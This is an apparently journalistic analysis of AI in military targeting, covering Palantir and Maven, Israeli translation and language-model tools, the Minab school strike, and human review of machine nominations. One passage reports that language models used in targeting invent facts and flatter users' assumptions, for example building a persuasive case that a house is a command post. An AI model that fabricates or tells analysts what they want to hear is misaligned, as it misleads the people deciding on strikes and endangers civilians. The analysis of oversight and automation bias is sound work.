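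There is good evidence of a narrower role. Palantir's Gotham platform combines satellite, drone and other intelligence data. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) cites reporting from early 2024 that Ukraine's military used the company's technology to analyse intelligence and plan operations. In May 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, credited Palantir with a system for analysing Russian air attacks and tools for handling intelligence, according to Razom UA's *Palantir in Kyiv*. Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (2026) reported that he also said its technology helps to plan strikes deep inside Russia. Targets there are harder to identify than at the front line, because many of the buildings and vehicles around them are civilian.

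None of this shows that Palantir's software handles most of Ukraine's targeting. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian technology organisation Dignitas, told CEPA that Palantir was used mostly at command centres with strong internet connections, while Delta and Kropyva also work offline. Nobody has published a count of strikes planned with Palantir's software to compare with Delta's. In May 2026, Karp made a more modest claim, telling Litnarovych (2026), in *Easy-to-Use, Interactive, Adaptive*, that Palantir had supported parts of Ukraine's targeting system but that Ukrainian engineers and soldiers had largely shaped it.

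## Language models and speech analysis in targeting

The detection programs in Maven and Delta search images for vehicles and people. Armies rely heavily on phone calls and messages to identify those people. Until recently, someone who knew the language had to listen to the calls or read the messages, but software now does much of this work. Speech recognition turns a recording into text, and machine translation puts the text into the analyst's language. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can then summarise the text or answer questions about it. The model learns which words tend to follow which from huge amounts of writing, and it writes its answers by predicting one piece of text after another.

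### From a phone call to a target file

Armies automate speech analysis because they record more conversations than their staff can listen to. If an agency collected a million two-minute calls a day, it would need more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts to listen to every call once.

Suppose one of those calls comes from Ahmad Saleh, a builder, who tells a customer to leave a payment at his brother's house. The Arabic word he uses for "payment" can also mean the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The table shows how an invented system processes the call.

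| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Recording | The audio, the time and both phone numbers |
| Transcription | The correct Arabic words |
| Translation | "Leave the launcher grip at my brother's house. I'll collect it tonight." |
| Search | The call appears when an analyst looks for weapons terms |
| Linking | The software attaches the call to a different Ahmad Saleh, a suspected fighter, and adds the address of that man's brother |
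| Summary | "Ahmad Saleh, a suspected fighter, will collect part of a grenade launcher from his brother's house tonight." |

The summary reads well but contains two serious mistakes. An analyst who compares it with the translation will find that they agree, because the language model has summarised its material correctly. Someone has to go back to the Arabic to catch the first mistake and find out who uses the phone to catch the second.

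As with SKYNET, most results can be wrong even when the error rate is low. Suppose 10,000 of the day's calls mention a payment, and the software mistranslates the word in 1 per cent of them. A search for launcher parts then returns 100 calls about money. If it also returns 20 calls that really are about launchers, only one result in six is correct.

### Errors in Israeli intelligence files

An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press about a real case in which translation software confused the ambiguous word's two meanings and the person checking the translation at first missed the error. The officer, who was there by chance, caught it and said it could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists.

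He also described a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", which was the only incriminating evidence attached to several people's profiles. It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 school students from one part of Gaza. The officer caught that mistake too, but he said he had seen other targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic into Hebrew. He spoke anonymously and gave no error rate.

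The military told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. This is the right kind of check, but in the "payment" case someone checked the translation and missed the error. Reviewers can also skip the audio, since a person's profile shows who called whom and when, and listening takes an extra step.

An officer who had used Lavender told the Associated Press that its rankings drew partly on intercepted calls. A mistranslated call can therefore count against someone twice, because it can raise his score and an analyst may then treat the score and the call as separate evidence.

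### Unit 8200's own models and its commercial ones

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, built some of this software itself. According to the London Review of Books, soldiers developed speech-to-text software for Palestinian Arabic and tagged phrases for keyword searches to flag. The unit's smaller language models classify, transcribe and translate conversations, according to *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian. Commanders in the West Bank can therefore read intercepted material in Hebrew without waiting for the unit's language centres.

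The army also bought commercial tools. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), a shorter version of the Associated Press investigation, reported that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the attack of 7 October 2023. An intelligence officer said he used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to search large collections of text for exchanges such as people giving each other directions. Staff could then cross-reference the results with the army's own systems to pinpoint locations.

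The 200-fold rise was in computing use, not in the number of targets, and usage before the war may have been very low. The company data showed that the Israeli army made heavy use of transcription, translation and OpenAI models, but not which OpenAI models it used. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its speech recognition model, sometimes adds sentences to transcripts that nobody said, though there is no public evidence that the army used Whisper on intercepted calls.

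Unit 8200 has also been training its own large language model. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project to +972 Magazine and its partners, and one said the training material contained 100 billion words of Arabic. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, had described it in a public lecture in 2024. He said that OpenAI had refused the unit direct access to its model, and that existing models handled formal Arabic but not spoken dialects. Few transcripts of spoken Arabic exist online, so everyday calls were useful as training data even if they had no intelligence value.

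The unit wanted a system that could answer questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said such a model could tell an officer whether two people had ever met. He warned that the answers often make no sense. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had started using it. Its sources' examples of the smaller models mostly concern arrests in the West Bank, so they are not evidence that a language model chose targets for airstrikes. The army declined to answer specific questions and said professionals oversee any use of such tools.

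### Microsoft withdraws some services

In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It confirmed it supplied translation services, but said it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds. Fortune reported that Microsoft declined to tell the Associated Press how its models had helped translate and sort intelligence used to select targets.

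That August, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, another joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, reported that Unit 8200 kept recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July, according to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). Globes' *Israel uses Microsoft Azure to spy on Palestinians* reported that three sources from the unit said the cloud system had made it easier to prepare airstrikes.

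On 25 September Microsoft cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. Its president explained the decision to employees in a letter, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). The company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith based the decision on Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians and did not mention airstrikes. The review covered Microsoft's business records, not the customer's files, so it could neither confirm nor refute the claim about targeting.

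The practical effect may have been small. According to Berger, Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the move and backed up its data, and that the army had lost no operational capability. The officials had reason to play down the loss, but a supplier can't easily stop a customer that can copy its data elsewhere.

### Claude in the Maven Smart System

The US military's best-known language model for targeting is Anthropic's Claude, which runs inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, several news outlets described Claude as central to the campaign.

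Most of these accounts relay one Washington Post report, which cited three people familiar with the system, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*. According to The Decoder's summary, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The system is the whole platform, which also contains detection models and databases, so the coordinates may not have come from Claude. Responsible Statecraft says the system suggested the targets before the first attack, while Military Times says it did so in the first 24 hours, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

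Military Times is more specific about Claude. It reports that the model ranks targets by strategic importance "semi-autonomously" and drafts a legal justification for each strike, but gives no source for either claim. If Claude does draft the justifications, a lawyer may begin with a finished argument. For example, an old database entry might list a building as a barracks even though the soldiers left years ago. The model could correctly explain why a barracks is a military objective, and the draft would contain no legal error. The lawyer would have to check the entry, and a well-written draft may make that seem less necessary.

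Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. For example, when a detector draws a box around a truck, the user can look at the picture inside the box, but a user who reads a language model's summary may never open the original documents.

Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that the US military knows language models tend to invent facts (hallucination) and agree too readily with the user (sycophancy), but in her view it does not yet have adequate remedies. An analyst who asks for evidence that a house is a command post may get a persuasive case for it, and might get a more balanced answer by asking what the house is used for. Language models' output is also usually partly random, so staff who ask for the same ranking twice may get two different lists. Repeating the question can reveal that inconsistency,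 but not a mistake in the underlying files, which would produce the same wrong answer each time.

The same tools can also prevent mistakes. A model that searches thousands of reports may find the one that says a house has changed owners, which a hurried analyst would have missed. Nobody has published figures showing whether Maven's users find more such errors than they accept.

### What it means to process 5,000 targets

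GZERO Media does not define the word "process" in Manson's figures of 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them.

The word cannot mean "strike". Cameron Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets hit in 38 days averages about 340 a day, so a system running at 5,000 a day would process nearly 15 targets for every one struck. The word also doesn't seem to mean "decide", because at the 1,000 decisions an hour that Vice Admiral Whitworth claimed for Maven, the platform would reach 5,000 in five hours.

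This most likely means that the platform can collect and summarise the relevant documents and prepare an entry for that many possible targets. A language model speeds up the reading and writing steps most. But language models may not have caused the whole increase, because Palantir may have changed other parts of the platform in the same period.

If officers spent five minutes checking each entry, 1,000 entries would take seven people a 12-hour shift, and 5,000 would take 35 people. With only seven people, each of the 5,000 entries would get one minute. Defense One (2026) warns that the Pentagon's push to deploy AI faster could overwhelm planners' ability to validate data.

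It would also be hard to trace a bad strike to a language model. US Central Command told Airwars that it had "no way of knowing" whether algorithms had helped to identify the target of a particular strike in Iraq in 2024.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic does not allow customers to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, and it refused when the Pentagon wanted it to remove the safeguards against these uses. According to *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), President Trump then told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company, but the military reportedly still used Claude in the attack on Iran. On 5 March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Airwars called punitive.

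Anthropic can argue that a supplier need not sell a product for uses it considers unsafe. The Pentagon has reason to worry about depending on a company that can restrict its software. Berger had raised a similar concern about Microsoft, warning that security agencies may avoid private suppliers if companies cut off services on their own authority.

Anthropic's two restrictions, on autonomous attack and domestic surveillance, do not cover Claude's reported work in Iran. Ranking targets for officers to approve is decision support, and surveillance of Iranians is not domestic. Claude could therefore still have been used for that work even if Anthropic had won the dispute outright.

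Responsible Statecraft reports that, according to the Washington Post's sources, Claude would remain in Maven despite the ban until the Pentagon found a substitute. In May 2026, GZERO Media still listed Claude among Maven's language models, but did not say which others the platform used or whether Claude's replacement had begun.

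## The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were using the Maven Smart System to prepare their targets, and critics soon blamed artificial intelligence for the choice of the school as a target.

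The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public evidence is mainly satellite images and statements by anonymous officials. In September 2026, Bloomberg published the most detailed account, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Some of its sources were directly involved in the inquiry. They blamed accumulated small mistakes and missed opportunities rather than one disastrous decision.

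### A headquarters that became a school

The school stood beside a compound of the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) traces changes to the site through satellite images. In October 2013, the building was inside the compound, behind a wall with raised guard posts and a controlled entrance. By October 2016, new walls separated the north-eastern corner from the rest of the compound, the corner had three gates of its own, and two of the guard posts were gone. Images from 2017 and 2018 show the grounds and walls painted like those of other schools in the area. According to Bloomberg, a 2018 image also shows a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings. A satellite image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, shows people in front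 of the building.

A representative of Iranian teachers' unions told Amnesty International that the building had once been the compound's command headquarters. If so, the US database entry was probably correct when an analyst wrote it. Amnesty International could not establish when the building became a school, but public sources identified it as one. Stewart and Ali cited archived copies of the school's official website in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, a Reuters report from the first week of the war. Albergotti notes that the school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

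At least one American analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which targeting staff use. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but that the findings never reached the database. They may have been describing the same failure. In February 2026, more than nine years after the new walls appeared, the database still listed the school as an IRGC facility.

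That entry also weakened the later safeguards. Military experts told Albergotti that the United States would have taken the site off its target list if it had identified it as a school. But the no-strike list could not protect the school if nobody had added it, and an officer who read only the main entry would have had no reason to ask the intelligence agencies for extra vetting.

### Preparing the first day's targets

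The Pentagon wanted the opening strikes to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority for Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Staff entered the Minab record into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Central Command officers created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a March New York Times report on the inquiry's preliminary findings, cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

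In July CNN reported, citing three sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". The sources said this decision contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab, which relays their account, does not name the platform or say how many records carried an alert. An alert on only a few records would have been a pointed warning about those sites, but if thousands carried one, officials would have known that the Minab entry was old and still had little reason to examine it before the others.

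Analysts could not update all the information before the attack began, but a narrower check might have been enough for Minab, where new walls and gates were visible in commercial satellite images. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare a recent image of a site with an old one, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 21 analysts. The 15 minutes is a guess, and some sites would take much longer.

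According to Albergotti, reviewers normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a pixel-by-pixel comparison of satellite images by computer vision software. This is the software best suited to finding a new wall, but under this procedure it is used only when a reviewer is already suspicious. It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison at Minab.

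Teams that specialize in civilian harm might also have asked what the building was. They map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is likely to be there, and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration had expanded these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut the staff of several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

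None of the remaining specialists reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this both to the cuts and to a decision to leave the group out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is uncertain whether one would have raised doubts about this target. Mapping civilian surroundings should reveal a building with a playground and a website. But one person could hardly have reviewed the first day's list of more than 1,000 targets, so after the cuts, including the group in planning might have made little difference.

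*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes an impeachment resolution against Hegseth in which Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, links the strike to the dismantling of these teams and the removal of the most senior military lawyers.

### The strike and the death toll

The first strikes on Iran came at 9.45 a.m. local time on a Saturday, which is a school day there. Amnesty International's contacts said staff began calling parents at about 10 a.m., some 15 minutes before the government announced the closure of all schools. A satellite image taken at 10.23 shows the school and the compound undamaged. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45. Many pupils lived in villages outside the town, and their families arrived too late. One resident said the principals and teachers had stayed to get the children out and that most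 of them died.

The strike destroyed the western half of the school building. At least 12 other structures in the compound were damaged or destroyed, the nearest about 74 metres from the school. At that distance, it is unlikely that the missiles were aimed at a neighbouring building and missed. The distance also fits the explanation that planners treated the school as part of the base.

Reports differ on the timing of the strike. A weapons expert told Stewart and Ali that multiple munitions had hit the school and compound at almost the same time. A photograph caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. The difference matters because attackers must stop an attack once they learn that the target is civilian, and 40 minutes might have been enough time for someone to find out.

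Estimates of the death toll also vary. Iran had cut off the internet, and Amnesty International could not visit the site or confirm the number independently. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and coffins. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives a count by independent investigators, and *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (The National, 2026) gives the figures of a UN fact-finding mission.

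| Who gave the figure | Reported in | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, to The New York Times | Human Rights Watch | at least 175 | not given |
| Iranian authorities, March | Amnesty International | 168 | at least 110 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | DeCamp | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Independent investigators | Shalev | 157 | 123 |
| Bloomberg, September | Los Angeles Times | more than 150 | at least 123 |
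| UN fact-finding mission, September | The National | more than 150 | about 120 |

The later totals are lower and close together, and the prosecutor's is the most specific. He counted 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. His count is more credible because it is lower than the ones Iranian officials gave in March, and they had an interest in a high number. The New Arab attributes a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers to Iranian state media, but 168 was probably the reported total for all the dead, including adults.

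### Three claims about the software

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. He argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human-led systems, and a simple internet search would have found the school. Six months later, officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

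Both groups of sources trace the strike to an outdated record. The phrase "AI was to blame" combines three claims, and the sources' disagreement is easier to judge if each claim is considered separately.

There is little evidence for the claim that the software made the error. The wrong classification was in the record before anyone entered it into Maven, and neither group of sources says that a detection model or a language model mistook the school for a base. Maven may have helped move the site up the list of first-day targets. But a naval headquarters would have been a sensible priority, so even a sound ranking would have produced the same result if it relied on the false record.

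Another claim is that the software failed to catch the error. Maven evidently did not stop the strike, but this is a fault only if catching stale records was part of its job. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, and added that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract. An officer who sees a target on the screen without a warning may assume that something has checked it, whatever the contract says about liability.

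After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that Maven could have done more checking before the war, but it doesn't show that the new functions would have prevented the strike on the school. If they could search only the main database, they would have missed the 2019 note, just as the targeting staff apparently did. To catch the error, they would have needed access to that note, recent images or the internet.

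CNN's account complicates the charge of over-reliance. If officials overrode a program's warning that the intelligence was old, they trusted the software too little. Both accounts can still be true if the warnings appeared in a program separate from Maven. Senior officials might have dismissed them there, while staff working in Maven saw no warning and took that as reassurance. This is a guess, and the inquiry's report could settle it by naming the platform and showing what each officer saw.

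A third claim is that the software's speed left people less time to catch the error. The officials told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets, including checking how each fits the operation's aims, took hours in past conflicts, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Saving time on paperwork can leave more time for checking if commanders do not use it to add targets. Here the administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise the list. People set that schedule, though Maven probably made it easier to meet.

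This claim has better support than the first, but it explains only the last stage. The record was wrong for nine years, and for most of that time there was no rush. The 2019 note had been in the wrong system for about seven of those years.

Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on what happened inside Central Command, because they were closer to the inquiry and spoke after it had gathered most of its evidence. Without the report, nobody outside can check their summary of it or tell how many officers "some personnel" means. Albergotti's sources still seem to have been right about where the error began, but he was premature in writing, less than three weeks after the strike, that the early speculation about AI had turned out to be wrong. In the same article, Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, warned of the risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs".

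### The UN mission's finding

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever tools they use. On 17 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its conclusion that the attackers in Minab had not done so. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding.

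*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) says the mission found that the United States had "intentionally targeted" the school building. The finding means that US forces aimed at the building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base, not that they knew it was a school. The mission said that the failure to identify it went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the mission found that the United States had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

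Whether the people responsible were reckless therefore depends on what they knew. CNN's account would support a finding of recklessness if the officials who dismissed the alerts understood that some of the sites in the old records might now be civilian buildings. An officer who received the finished target without any alert would be harder to call reckless.

Reuters also reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources instead cited the building's old classification as an IRGC facility. Both explanations could be true, because staff who thought the building was still a headquarters might easily have believed that a commander was inside.

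Amnesty International also criticised Iran for placing a school next to a military compound. Iran has a duty to keep civilians away from military targets, but an attacker must still verify its target even if Iran fails in that duty.

### The American position and the inquiry

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said on 9 March that "Iran or somebody else" carried out the attack. In June he said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. But Bloomberg's sources said that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the missiles were American. Shalev reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors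 cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman responded to the UN mission's finding by saying that the UN Human Rights Council, which the mission reports to, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead the investigation. The findings reached Central Command in April, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a second CNN report from July. An official attributed the further delay to the need to examine mistakes going back years.

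By early July, military leaders had still not ordered the usual next stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, generally from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the available intelligence on a strike. One source said this review could not take place during the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when the agency's assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. Central Command also shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a few officers, while commanders were still launching strikes and may have been using other old records with the same defect.

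Bloomberg's sources said in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The following month, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that the report would not be published until after the congressional elections on 3 November, though the date was not final. More than 70 Democratic members of Congress had written to Hegseth on 8 October demanding answers about civilian casualties. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. In mid-October a Pentagon official said that the investigation was still going on, and the 30 days would not begin while that remained the official position.

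## How much review a machine's nomination receives

The Israeli and US militaries both say people, not software, decide what to strike. Some officers who handled the software's nominations say they barely checked them.

An IDF spokesman repeated in April 2024 that Israel's rules require an analyst to check each target independently, and then an intelligence officer and a field commander to approve it (UPI, 2024). The IDF told The Guardian that staff must also weigh the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, and Gal Dahan describe a "target room" where lawyers and more senior intelligence officers study the software's recommendations. Opinio Juris reports Mimran as saying that lawyers and commanders sometimes send a target back, but gives no figure for how often.

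Admiral Cooper of U.S. Central Command said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in remarks that Democracy Now! replayed in *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. He also praised AI tools for reducing work that had taken hours or days to seconds. His promise does not cover how much a person checks before making the decision.

### What the operators describe

One Israeli officer told Yuval Abraham, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target," according to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University website. Abraham reports that the officer used the time to make sure that the person the Lavender software had marked was male, and said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". Early in the war, officers did not have to find out why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. The officer called B., quoted by Common Dreams, said that a person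 had to verify the target "for just a few seconds", although staff had done checks at first.

Nobody has published an average review time, but the IDF did not explicitly deny the reported 20 seconds, as Christopher Elliott noted in Opinio Juris. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Washington Post's investigation in calling the reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect", and argues that Lavender's use instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. Both accounts could be true, because a commander who accepts a 10 per cent error rate may also let officers spend 20 seconds on a check. The Post's range of three minutes to five hours was for the targets centre, where staff may have checked buildings more slowly than other units checked junior suspects.

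The American account is less detailed. GZERO Media reports that Katrina Manson's artillery targeter was sceptical of the software at first, but came round and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why the machine had flagged each target. The report gives no timings or error rate, and a click in Maven passes a target to other people rather than firing a weapon. He may also have clicked "accept" because the suggestions were good. Accepting 99 suggestions out of 100 is reasonable if 99 are right, but if only 90 are, the officer has accepted at least nine wrong ones.

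### What longer checks would have cost

According to Abraham, Lavender had marked 37,000 people. The table shows how much work it would take to check each of them once at four speeds, including the targets centre's fastest and slowest.

| Time per person | Total hours | Officers needed to finish in 30 days of 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1, who would finish in 17 or 18 days |
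| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 5 or 6 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 51 or 52 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 514 |

A lack of staff does not fully explain a 20-second check. Spending half an hour on each nomination would have been a lot of work, but the targets centre alone reportedly had about 300 soldiers. Not all of them could have judged intelligence about a person, and the list kept changing, but the army also seems to have decided that junior suspects did not warrant a longer check.

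The harm from that decision depends on how many mistakes a longer check would have caught. If a tenth of the 37,000 were wrongly marked and a half-hour check caught half of those mistakes, it would have removed 1,850 people from the list. The longer checks would have taken about ten extra hours of work for each person removed, or less per person spared if we also count the relatives and neighbours who would have died in the same strikes.

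### Why time is a poor measure

In a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, a program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and asked soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps to confirm it. They did, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Twenty seconds may be enough for that check, because the soldiers could look at the tank. An officer with only a name and a score could spend half an hour rereading the phone records behind the score and still not learn that the suspect has given the phone to his brother.

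To stop a mistaken strike, a reviewer must have evidence that contradicts the software, notice it and refuse the target. Suppose reviewers have such evidence for 40 per cent of the wrong nominations, notice it half the time, and refuse the target in 80 per cent of the cases where they notice it. They would then stop 16 per cent of the mistakes (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8). More time mainly helps them notice the evidence, and even if they always noticed it, they would stop only 32 per cent. Doubling the share of wrong nominations for which they have contrary evidence would also raise the figure to 32 per cent, with no extra time.

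Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. Cox, the former US military lawyer who criticised Elliott's article, wrote that he had taken part in thousands of target reviews and very often found problems that a non-specialist would have missed. On several occasions, he wrote, raising these problems prevented a mistake that would have killed or injured civilians. He had expertise, time, and commanders who listened, though the account is his own and describes a late stage of the war in Afghanistan, when there were fewer targets to review.

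The authority to reject a target is a weaker check if using it can hurt the reviewer. Israeli officers described pressure to produce more targets. Under that pressure, a careful reviewer looks slow, and nobody may ever learn which of the rejected targets were wrongly nominated.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Democracy Now! that people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendations without corroborating them, especially under the time pressure of war. Researchers call this automation bias, or relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that they should rely on it.

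Both over-reliance on automated systems and aversion to them have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two Patriot missile accidents in 2003 that killed three people, after failures in the system's identification and tracking combined with a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues give the cruiser USS Vincennes as an example of aversion. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

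Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. They usually received advice after answering. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, either extensively tested or still in training, and was randomly right or wrong. People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

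According to the statistical model, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people who knew somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source.

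In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

| | General public | Cadets |
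|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same, as a share of trials with wrong advice (statistical model) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Same, as a share of trials in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer (rough estimate) | 35% | 10% |

The last row is based on the assumptions that half the advice was wrong and that people's first answers were as accurate as during practice. The cadets resisted bad advice better on every measure. They were also better at identifying aircraft, but a gap in resisting bad advice remained after the model adjusted for practice scores. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two.

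Kahn and colleagues report that both groups often rejected correct AI advice, the public in 45.1 per cent of trials and the cadets in 44.4 per cent. They conclude that aversion is more common than automation bias. These figures are probably far too high. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, about the number 236 cadets would produce if the study counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the advice matched their first answer. About 258 of those trials would have contained correct advice, and the study counts 229 rejections of it. People who identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly are very unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often. In most of those 229 trials, the cadet had probably kept an answer that was already right.

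In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found much more deference in a task where participants could not check the advice. They asked 135 undergraduates to imagine directing an armed drone, and showed them pictures of civilians and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer at random. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

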